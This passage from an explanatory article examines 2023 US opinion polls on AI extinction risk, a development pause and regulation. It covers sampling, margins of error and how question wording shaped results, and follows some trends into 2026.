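# Public opinion polls on AI risk and regulation in 2023

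## The events of 2023 and how opinion polls are made

In an opinion poll on artificial intelligence (AI), a pollster asks a sample of people what they think about the technology and uses their answers to estimate what the whole population thinks. Pollsters did this only occasionally before 2023, when it became common, mostly in the United States. Monmouth University in New Jersey repeated questions it had put to Americans in 2015, and the Pew Research Center, Ipsos and YouGov also ran polls. In August, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group and think tank, launched and began to commission more. Pollsters mainly wanted to know whether people feared that AI could end humanity, and whether they wanted the government to regulate it and its developers to pause.

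### The year's events

Public interest in AI grew after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by early February 2023. The Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned adults in late January and found that 60% had heard of products of this kind. It finished the interviews on 30 January, before the public warnings about AI that spring.

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for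 a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. A pollster who asks about "pausing AI" in a few words may leave out these exceptions.

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records him suggesting that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capability, and warning that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Center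 for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll as evidence that 61% of Americans "believe AI threatens humanity's future".

Governments acted in the second half of the year. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). On 30 October, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required AI developers to run safety tests and disclose the results to the government (ExecutiveGov, 2023). Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government (2023) announced on the first day that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and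 the European Union had agreed a declaration on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI.

### Who answers

For a random-sample poll, the pollster picks people by chance from nearly the whole population. Monmouth polled by telephone, reaching 281 adults on landlines and 524 on cell phones. It reached most of them through randomly generated numbers, some through lists, and 84 through a pool of people who had taken part in earlier Monmouth polls. The Pew Research Center draws home addresses at random from a list and invites people by post to join a standing panel, whose members then answer surveys online or by phone. Many people refuse. The Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) points out that researchers know the chance of drawing each address or number, but not the chance that the person contacted will agree to join.

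In an opt-in panel, people sign up themselves, often after seeing an advertisement or visiting a website that offers rewards for surveys. The pollster then builds a sample from these volunteers that resembles the population. This costs much less than recruiting strangers at random. YouGov, whose polls appear throughout the debate on AI, uses this kind of panel.

Neither method produces a sample that matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Suppose that half of those who respond have a university degree, but only a third of all adults do. The pollster then counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a third. If 40% of the graduates and 60% of the others favour a pause, the unweighted result is 50% and the weighted one 53%. Monmouth weighted its sample by region,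 age, education, gender and race to match census figures. Pollsters who weight by education assume that the non-graduates who answered think like those who did not. This can fail when the two groups differ in something the pollster did not weight for. People who take online surveys for rewards may well be more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and education, which could make them either more or less favourable towards AI.

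A poll's accuracy depends partly on how its sample is chosen. The Pew Research Center's 2023 comparison checked three random panels and three opt-in samples against official figures on 28 subjects, such as voting, health and work. The random panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults on food stamps by 16 points. All three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Pew runs a random panel itself, so it has some stake in the result, but the gap is wide and anyone can check the official figures.

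There is no official count of how many Americans worry about AI, so nobody can directly measure the error in an opt-in poll on the subject, and it may not be 5.8 points. In the Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on fake respondents, Courtney Kennedy, the center's head of methods, says opt-in and random polls may give similar results when the aim is only to measure what all adults think on a topic. She trusts opt-in figures much less for young adults and for rare behaviours, partly because people who rush through surveys for the money tend to answer "yes" or "approve". That habit could inflate support for regulation in opt-in polls where "yes" means support. The trouble has grown since 2023. *Opt-in Online Research*, by the pollster Gary Langer (2026), cites research that found signs of AI programs posing as respondents in 6% to about 20% of cases on most of the panels it examined. It also notes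 that YouGov admitted fraudulent respondents had shifted the main result of a 2024 survey on churchgoing by a few points.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the population by luck. The margin of error gives the size of that luck: in 95 polls out of 100, the result should fall within the margin of what the pollster would have found by interviewing everybody. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and everyone responds, the margin in its largest form (when opinion divides evenly) is

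1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of people in the sample. With Monmouth's 805 respondents this gives 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

Monmouth, however, reported a margin of 5.7 points, "adjusted for sample design effects". The design effect is the loss of precision caused by how the pollster drew and weighted the sample. When some respondents count for much more than others, the result depends on fewer people, and chance affects it more. Solving the formula for n with a margin of 5.7 points gives 296, so Monmouth's 805 interviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of 300 people. When Monmouth reports that 55% of adults hold some view, the range that allows for chance alone is about 49% to 61%.

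This does not make Monmouth's poll worse than one with a stated margin of 3 points, because many pollsters leave out the design effect, as Langer Research Associates notes on the page of its margin-of-error calculator, and their polls look more precise than they are. A stated margin of 3.1 points for a sample of 1,000 is what the plain formula gives with no adjustment. The margin is also wider for any subgroup of the sample. In an example from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, the margin is about 3 points for a poll of 1,000 adults but 6.9 points for the 200 Hispanic respondents within it. A gap of a few points between younger and older people, for example, may therefore be only sampling error.

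Calculating a margin of error for an opt-in poll has no proper basis, because the respondents were not chosen at random. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) restricts the margin of error to random samples. Some online pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval", which has the same plus-or-minus form but depends on assumptions about the sample that are hard to check. For both types of poll, the figure covers only chance variation in sampling. It does not include the effect of a badly worded question, which can move a result by far more than 5.7 points.

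### How a question shapes its answer

A poll question can sway answers by giving one side's argument. "Some experts warn that AI could escape human control. Do you support a pause in its development?" will probably draw more support than the second sentence alone, and a pollster could push the other way by mentioning medical discoveries that a pause might delay. The Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003. In that poll, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

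The agree/disagree format, as in "Do you agree or disagree that AI companies need stricter rules?", also biases answers. Some people, especially those with less education or less knowledge of the subject, agree with almost any statement that an interviewer reads to them, which is called *acquiescence bias*. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* describes the same tendency to answer "true" and "yes". Pew advises asking people to choose between two statements, such as "AI companies need stricter rules" and "The present rules are strict enough".

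Leaving out a "don't know" option can inflate both support and opposition. Suppose 40% of people favour a new AI agency, 30% oppose it and 30% have no idea. If the pollster offers only "favour" and "oppose", and the undecided split in the same proportion as everyone else, the result will be 57% in favour. Monmouth's interviewers accepted "don't know" as an answer but did not offer it, and only 4% gave it when asked whether to create an agency for AI. It is unlikely that the other 96% all had a settled opinion in January 2023.

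Earlier questions also affect the answers to later ones. A pollster who asks about voice-cloning scams and lost jobs before asking about regulation has already made people think about those harms. In December 2008, Pew asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. 88% were dissatisfied when the question came right after one about President George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% when it didn't.

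To judge any of this, a reader needs the topline, the published list of a poll's exact questions and the share of respondents who gave each answer. Monmouth's topline, for instance, shows that respondents were asked about students cheating with ChatGPT, about armed drones and about AI in nuclear power plants just before the question about a threat to the human race. A poll with one fixed question order cannot show whether the earlier questions raised their worry.

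A split-sample test can show whether a question's wording affects the answers. The pollster divides respondents into groups at random and gives each group a different version of the question, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. In January 2002 Pew asked half a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy. When "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy", only 33% did. Splitting the sample makes the results less precise. If a simple random sample of 1,000 is split in half, the two groups must differ by about 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. YouGov ran a split-sample test on AI and extinction in 2023.

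### Five things that headlines run together

"Americans fear AI" can rest on answers to very different questions.

| What the pollster measures | An invented question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Worry about an outcome | How worried are you that AI could cause a catastrophe? |
| Belief that the outcome is likely | How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next 50 years? |
| Support for a policy | Do you favour or oppose compulsory safety tests for AI? |
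| Strength of that support | Would you still favour the tests if they delayed useful products by a year? |
| Salience (how much the issue matters to people unprompted, compared with others) | What is the most important problem facing the country today? |

People can worry about things they consider improbable, which is why they buy fire insurance. Monmouth asked how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat" to the existence of the human race, and a person who puts the odds at one in a hundred can honestly answer "very". Reporting such answers as a belief that AI will destroy humanity confuses how worried people are with how likely they think the outcome is.

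It is easy to express support for a policy in a survey. Compulsory safety tests sound sensible, and someone who has never thought about them can quickly say they favour them without caring much whether they happen. Asking whether people support the tests "strongly" or "somewhat" helps a little. Mentioning a drawback probably helps more, but the pollster then has to choose which one to mention, and so faces the problem of one-sided arguments again.

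Salience is the hardest thing to measure in a poll about AI, because asking about AI raises the subject. The Pew Research Center measured the strength of this effect after the 2008 presidential election, when it asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of the voters given a list of five issues, 58% picked the economy. Of those who answered in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list.

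## Random-sample polls on worry and regulation

In January 2023, before GPT-4 and the pause letter, the Monmouth University Polling Institute asked Americans what effect computers with artificial intelligence would have on society as a whole. Only 9% expected more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm than good and 46% expected about equal amounts. Monmouth had received almost the same answers in 2015. When Cambridge Reports/Research International asked the question in 1987, 39% expected more harm, close to the 2023 figure, but 20% expected more good, more than twice the 2023 share.

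### Worry about the human race

In Monmouth's polls, the share of adults who were very or somewhat worried that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. Most of the rise was among those who were "very worried", who went from 16% to 25%, while those who were "somewhat worried" went from 28% to 30%.

To check whether chance could explain the 11-point rise, we need a margin of error for the difference between the two polls. This is smaller than the sum of their margins, because two samples rarely both miss by a lot in opposite directions. It is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. The 2023 margin was 5.7 points. The 2015 poll had more respondents (1,005), so its margin was probably smaller, but even if it was also 5.7, the margin for the change is

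√(5.7² + 5.7²) ≈ 8.1 points

The rise is bigger than that, so it is probably not just luck in sampling.

The change since 2015 could still come partly from the order of the questions. Earlier in the 2023 interview, Monmouth asked about ChatGPT, AI-written news and cheating at school, and it gives no 2015 figures for those questions. Answers on society, jobs and quality of life, which came before these new questions, barely differed from 2015. But the questions on robotic nurses and AI in nuclear power plants also came after the new ones, and people were no more hostile to either than they had been in 2015.

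Worry increased with age in Monmouth's poll, from 46% of adults under 35 to 61% of those 55 and older, which conflicts with YouGov's online findings. These age groups are small, and if their sizes match their weighted shares of the sample, the margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 14 points.

In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll in May, 54% of Americans thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. In Monmouth's January poll, 41% expected more harm than good, but another 46% chose "about equal amounts". Quinnipiac seems to have offered no middle answer, and only 15% of its respondents chose neither side. A threat to humanity can also mean many things short of extinction. Just 24% of Quinnipiac's employed respondents were concerned that AI might replace them at work.

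### Concern about AI in daily life

Pew asks a milder main question, whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. From 31 July to 6 August 2023, it surveyed 11,201 adults from its random panel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 38% in December 2022 and 37% in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different. The 14-point rise in eight months is far too large to be sampling error in polls of this size, and Alec Tyson, an associate director of research at Pew, told TechNewsWorld that it was "a notable shift in public opinion".

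Over the same eight months, the share with equally mixed feelings fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were mostly excited fell from 15% to 10%. More people had also heard a lot about AI (33%, up from 26%), but this doesn't explain the rise in concern. The Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* shows that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little.

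Opinion was less negative when Pew asked about particular uses. The topline from the Pew Research Center (2023) has eight items, four for each half of the sample:

| Is AI doing more to help or hurt...? | Helps more | Hurts more | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People finding products and services online | 49% | 15% | 35% |
| Companies making safe cars and trucks | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| Doctors providing quality care | 37% | 20% | 42% |
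| People taking care of their health | 33% | 19% | 47% |
| People finding accurate information online | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| Companies providing quality customer service | 28% | 34% | 37% |
| Police maintaining public safety | 24% | 26% | 49% |
| People keeping their personal information private | 10% | 53% | 37% |

Privacy is the only item on which a majority saw harm. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer (last column), and between 35% and 49% of people chose it. Monmouth did not offer that option when it asked whether thinking machines would help or hurt jobs and the economy, and 73% said "hurt" while 4% said they didn't know. Many of that 73% might have chosen "not sure" if Monmouth had offered it.

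Neither this topline nor the one from Pew's July survey has a question about human extinction or a pause in AI development. Pew may still have asked about them, since it noted on the July topline that it was holding other questions for future release (Pew Research Center, 2023).

### Support for regulation, and doubts about the regulator

In the July survey, Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they worried more that government would go too far or not far enough in regulating the use of chatbots as they spread. Among them, 67% chose "not far enough" and 31% chose "too far".

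Ipsos got an even more lopsided answer when it polled 1,008 adults from 20 to 24 April through KnowledgePanel, its panel of people recruited through randomly chosen addresses. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, reports that 75% considered the "unchecked development of AI" the bigger risk, while 21% chose "government regulation slowing down the development of AI". The word "unchecked" probably raised the first figure, since few people favour anything described that way.

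Other answers in the same poll show that respondents did not simply want government control. In Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023), 53% said the companies developing AI were responsible for limiting its risks, and 44% said the government was. Yet 75% had little or no trust in those companies to develop AI with the public's well-being in mind, so at least 28% of respondents must have held the companies responsible despite having little or no trust in them.

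Fox News found a similar lack of faith in government. Its pollsters telephoned 1,004 registered voters, chosen at random from a voter file, from 21 to 24 April. Fox News reported that 76% "want the federal government to regulate" AI, but its pollsters had asked how important it was for the government to do so. 35% answered "very" and 41% "somewhat". Only 39% had at least some confidence that the government could regulate AI properly, and 59% had little or none. Someone who considers regulation important but expects the government to do it badly might well oppose a particular law, so the 76% does not measure support for any bill.

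### Five versions of the agency question

Several pollsters asked about a federal agency for AI. Monmouth asked whether people would favour or oppose one that works much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines and medical devices. Four other organisations put similar proposals to online samples in 2023: the research group Rethink Priorities, the consultancy Public First, the progressive polling group Data for Progress, and AIPI. AI Impacts lists their results and notes that all four may have an agenda. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shares.

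| Poll (2023) | What respondents judged | For | Against | Neither | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | Having an agency that works like the FDA | 55% | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Public First, March | Creating a new agency similar to the FDA | 50% | 23% | 27% | 68% |
| Data for Progress, March | Creating a dedicated federal agency | 62% | 27% | 11% | 70% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Whether an agency should regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs | 70% | 21% | 9% | 77% |
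| AIPI, July | A federal agency regulating the use of AI | 56% | 14% | 30% | 80% |

Supporters outnumber opponents in every row, by 14 to 49 points. Monmouth and AIPI found almost the same support, 55% and 56%, but Monmouth found 41% opposed and AIPI only 14%. Much of this difference is in the "neither" column, which includes 30% of AIPI's respondents. People with no view who have to pick a side, as in Monmouth's poll, may reject a new agency because that leaves things as they are. But this can't easily account for the whole gap, since 27 of those 30 points would have to go to "against" to match Monmouth's figure. AIPI also sampled voters rather than all adults, asked six months later and left the FDA out of its question.

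Support was 15 points higher in Rethink Priorities' poll than in Monmouth's. This gap is more puzzling, because both polls mentioned the FDA and few people in either were undecided. Rethink asked whether AI *should* be regulated by a federal agency, yes or no. Someone who wants AI regulated and doesn't care by whom can easily say yes to that, and people tend to agree with yes/no questions anyway. Rethink also polled after GPT-4 and the pause letter came out, and did so online rather than by telephone. Only a split-sample test could show how much each difference contributed.

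Public First found the lowest support. It asked whether a *new* agency was a "good idea" or a "bad idea", and more than a quarter of respondents chose neither. Data for Progress gave likely voters a neutral description of ChatGPT before asking its question. In *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI*, Kacholia presents the results as the opinions of voters who had learned what ChatGPT does, which many Americans in March 2023 had not. Data for Progress repeated the question in September, and the result was again 62% to 27%.

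The polls suggest that more Americans liked the idea of an AI agency than disliked it, and that a large minority had no firm opinion. A precise figure such as "70% want an AI agency" depends heavily on one pollster's wording.

### How much AI mattered

Very few people brought up AI unprompted. Gallup regularly asks a random sample of people by telephone to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. AI has no category of its own in the results. The closest is "advancement of computers/technology", which the Gallup (2024) topline shows below 0.5% in September and December 2023, with no mentions in October and November. Between 32% and 38% named an economic problem in those months. Some people who said "jobs" may have been thinking of AI, but unemployment and jobs together came to only 2% or 3%.

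In a May 2023 Fox News poll, 56% of voters said they were extremely or very concerned about AI. AI Impacts notes that AI ranked 13th among the 16 issues in the poll. A politician could reasonably conclude from these results that voters would approve of AI rules but would not punish anyone for failing to pass them.

This had changed little by 2026, at least by Gallup's measure. In *Most Important Problem*, 1% or less of respondents named a problem in the technology category in every month from March to September 2026, while 25% to 30% named the government or poor leadership.

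### What happened after 2023

Concern about AI jumped in Pew's 2023 polling and has stayed near that level since. The share more concerned than excited was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The overall share was stable, but opinion within age groups changed considerably. According to the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. As a result, worry about AI no longer rose with age in 2026, as it had in 2023.

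Other questions do show opinion getting worse. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, a barely statistically significant change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from about the same time, found a lower share, 65%, who said the government had done "too little". Annenberg also offered the answer "about the right amount", which 26% chose. Quinnipiac asked only whether the government was doing enough or not, and 13% said it was.

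Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has stayed low, at 38% in the Fox News poll of June 2025 compared with 39% in 2023, but the parties have switched positions. Fox News' *Regulate AI* reported that Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats in April 2023, when Biden was president. In June 2025, with Trump in office, 52% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats thought the government could regulate AI properly. The answers seem to reflect trust in whoever is president as much as views on AI.

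The party gap on regulation depends on how much the question is about government. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) describes support for regulation as similar in the two parties, which fits some polls much better than others. Monmouth found a 34-point gap in support for a federal agency to regulate AI (70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans in favour). But in the Fox poll, 71% of Republicans called federal regulation at least somewhat important, only 11 points fewer than Democrats. The Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* reports that 75% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans were more worried about too little regulation of chatbots than too much. Many Republicans seem to have wanted rules for AI but disliked the idea of another federal agency.

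The 2026 polls fit this explanation. When Quinnipiac University asked whether the government was doing enough, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said no, a gap of 29 points. The gap in Annenberg's poll was 24 points. Both questions invite people to judge the Trump administration. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey that instead had people choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. In that survey, which ran in July 2026 and ended on 1 August, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, a gap of 5 points. Rutgers used an opt-in sample of 5,154 adults, so some of the difference may come from who answered rather than from the question.

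## Online polls on extinction and a pause, and what their wording did

On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter, YouGov asked 20,810 adults from its opt-in panel three questions about AI. One was how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. Another 40% were not very or not at all concerned, and 13% were not sure.

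Support for a pause was much higher, but YouGov (2023) presented only the case for it. YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems, and quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those asked, 41% supported it strongly, 28% supported it somewhat, 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

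YouGov asked about a pause before it asked about extinction, so respondents had just read about risks to humanity when they rated their concern. Before that, it had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a follow-up from 7 to 11 April with 1,000 adult citizens and a different questionnaire.

### The follow-up on extinction

In the follow-up, YouGov first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, and how concerned people were about this, without mentioning any cause. It then asked about nine possible causes, including AI. Anyone who thought it "impossible" for AI to end the human race skipped the question on concern about AI. YouGov dropped the question on AI's intelligence and moved the pause question to after the ones on extinction.

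The result was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, even though respondents had not just read about the pause letter. This doesn't show that question order had no effect, because YouGov changed several things at once. A series of questions about the end of humanity may have raised concern by about as much as removing the pause letter lowered it. The "impossible" screen could hardly have reduced the figure, since only 10% chose that answer and few of them would have called themselves concerned.

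AI ranked fifth of the nine causes. Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first, with 66% of respondents at least somewhat concerned about each ending humanity. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI. An act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%) ranked below it.

Only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, while 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it and 46% that AI would. Anyone concerned about a specific cause should also be concerned about the general outcome. YouGov calls this discrepancy an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. The 3-point gap for AI could be chance, but the 23-point gap for nuclear weapons is far too large for that. Naming a cause seems to make people more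 concerned, probably because it gives them something to picture, and some of the 46% may not have been concerned about AI ending humanity until YouGov asked.

### From 61% to 4%

In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) point out that people asked "how concerned" they are about extinction might answer according to how probable it seems, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel. They polled 2,444 adults for Rethink Priorities on 14 April and asked about likelihood and worry separately. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for within 50 years. When people had to pick the single likeliest cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. In their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

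A Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 4,415 adults, from 9 to 15 May, produced the highest figure. Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans*, a reprint of the Reuters story, reports that 61% agreed, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. It's less clear what they agreed with, because the story doesn't quote the statement and paraphrases it in several ways: AI "could put the future of humanity at risk", "could threaten civilisation" or "poses risks to humanity". The headline also drops the "could" from "could threaten". Someone who expects AI to flood elections with lies, but not to kill anyone, could agree with any of the three paraphrases.

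| What people said in spring 2023 | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses risks to humanity (as reported) | Reuters/Ipsos, in Daily Maverick | 61% |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity, with no time limit | YouGov | 44% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to do so within 50 years | Elsey and Moss | 22% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to do so within 10 years | Elsey and Moss | 9% |
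| AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | Elsey and Moss | 4% |

Much of the drop from 44% to 22% probably comes from the time limit, since without one, a person who expects AI to wipe out humanity in 3,000 years can call it likely. The samples also differ. Elsey and Moss recruited through Prolific, an online pool that pays its members a small amount for each survey, and 48% of their respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9% in Monmouth's poll. They suggest that Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves made people imagine something more frightening. But Prolific's members may also like technology more than most people do. Elsey and Moss adjusted their results for age, education, party and other traits, and weighting by how often people used the internet barely changed them. Neither step can correct for a liking for technology that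 these traits don't capture.

Some respondents may have hidden their fears to avoid seeming unhinged. To check, Elsey and Moss asked them to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, both higher than the 9% who said so themselves. People could have understated their own fears or overestimated other people's, and Elsey and Moss could not tell which.

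When pollsters asked for a number, the answers varied even more. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 was 1% in Public First's poll and 15% in one that Rethink Priorities ran in June. AI Impacts argues that people's true estimate must be much lower than 15%, because they consider several other dangers bigger. If AI and three other dangers each had a 15% chance of ending humanity by 2100, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

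1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48%

The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that people's answers are consistent, and YouGov's respondents were more concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons than about extinction in general. Many of them probably had no estimate in mind until a pollster asked for one.

### Three versions of the pause question

YouGov also used its April follow-up to test whether the one-sided text had inflated support for a pause. It randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions. One had no arguments, one repeated the wording of 3 April, and one added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". The table below shows the results beside those of other polls that year. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

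| Poll (2023) | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | For a pause | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | None | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | For a pause | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | For and against | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | For and against | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
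| YouGov, 1–5 June | None | 56% | 20% | 24% | 74% |

YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here". Its test was too small to show that. About 333 people answered each version, and with support near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 333 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 333) ≈ 7.4 points

This formula is only a rough guide for an opt-in sample, and weighting would make the margin wider. The biggest gap between versions was 4 points, which could easily be chance but is also compatible with a real effect of up to about 11 points from the letter's argument. Most of the support did not come from the one-sided text, since 57% backed a pause without reading any argument.

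The gap between YouGov's two April polls is more surprising. The same wording drew 69% support on 3 April and 61% a week later, a bigger difference than any within the test. The sampling error on that gap is about 5 points, nearly all of it from the 333 people in the follow-up, because the 3 April sample was so large. Something besides wording and chance probably lowered support. The letter was no longer news, and people in the follow-up had just been thinking about nuclear war and asteroids, which may have made a pause seem less urgent.

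Elsey and Moss found 51% support, less than YouGov, although they too gave both sides. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, and attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders", which made the sides look more equal. They also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. The neutral answer doesn't explain the whole difference, because support was lower even among those who took a side (67%, compared with 75% in YouGov's two-sided version).

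Support for a pause hardly changed over the summer. In June, YouGov asked the version without arguments (*Views on AI*, 2023), and 30% were strongly and 26% somewhat in favour. In August, 36% were strongly and 22% somewhat in favour. AI Impacts lists 58% as *strongly* in favour in August, but this appears to be the combined total. Support was 49% when AIPI asked about a legally enforced pause.

None of these questions offered a milder alternative to a pause. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University gave people four options for the pace of AI development. 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. That is a bigger demand than a six-month pause, but some of the people who backed a pause in 2023 might well have preferred a slowdown if YouGov had offered one.

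### Agreement with the extinction statement

A few days after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, YouGov asked 2,000 adult citizens whether they agreed with it. Of these, 25% agreed strongly, 30% agreed somewhat, 18% disagreed and 27% were not sure. Rethink Priorities found 59% agreement in June, and AIPI found 70% agreement among voters.

AIPI used YouGov for its polls, so a different panel can't explain the 15-point gap between those two results. The large number of undecided people might explain much of it. Among respondents to YouGov's own poll who had an opinion, 75% agreed. A poll may leave fewer people unsure if it surveys voters or has already discussed AI's dangers. The agree/disagree format also favours agreement.

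Most people wanted AI treated as a priority "alongside" nuclear war, even though only 4% of Rethink's April respondents considered it the most likely cause of extinction. These results are compatible because people could support making AI a priority without ranking the risks or giving anything up, and someone who thinks extinction by AI is very unlikely can still want governments to prevent it.

### Later answers to YouGov's extinction question

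Concern about extinction fell after 2023 and then recovered. YouGov (2023) found 43% very or somewhat concerned on 20 November, soon after the Bletchley summit. A year later the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) reports 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) shows 45% in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026. The rise from 36% to 45% exceeds the roughly 5 or 6 points that sampling error could explain in the later samples, which had about 1,100 people each.

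The political pattern of concern about AI changed more than the overall level. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of 2020 Trump voters thought AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Biden voters. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023 but barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

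Other pollsters' figures from 2026 are as far apart as those from 2023. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 28 points more than YouGov had found in the spring. Quinnipiac's poll followed new warnings about rogue AI agents, but its question was also easier to agree with, since many things could *potentially threaten* survival without ending the human race. Also, 18% of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. By contrast, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought extinction by AI *likely*. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

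### Were the old or the young more worried?

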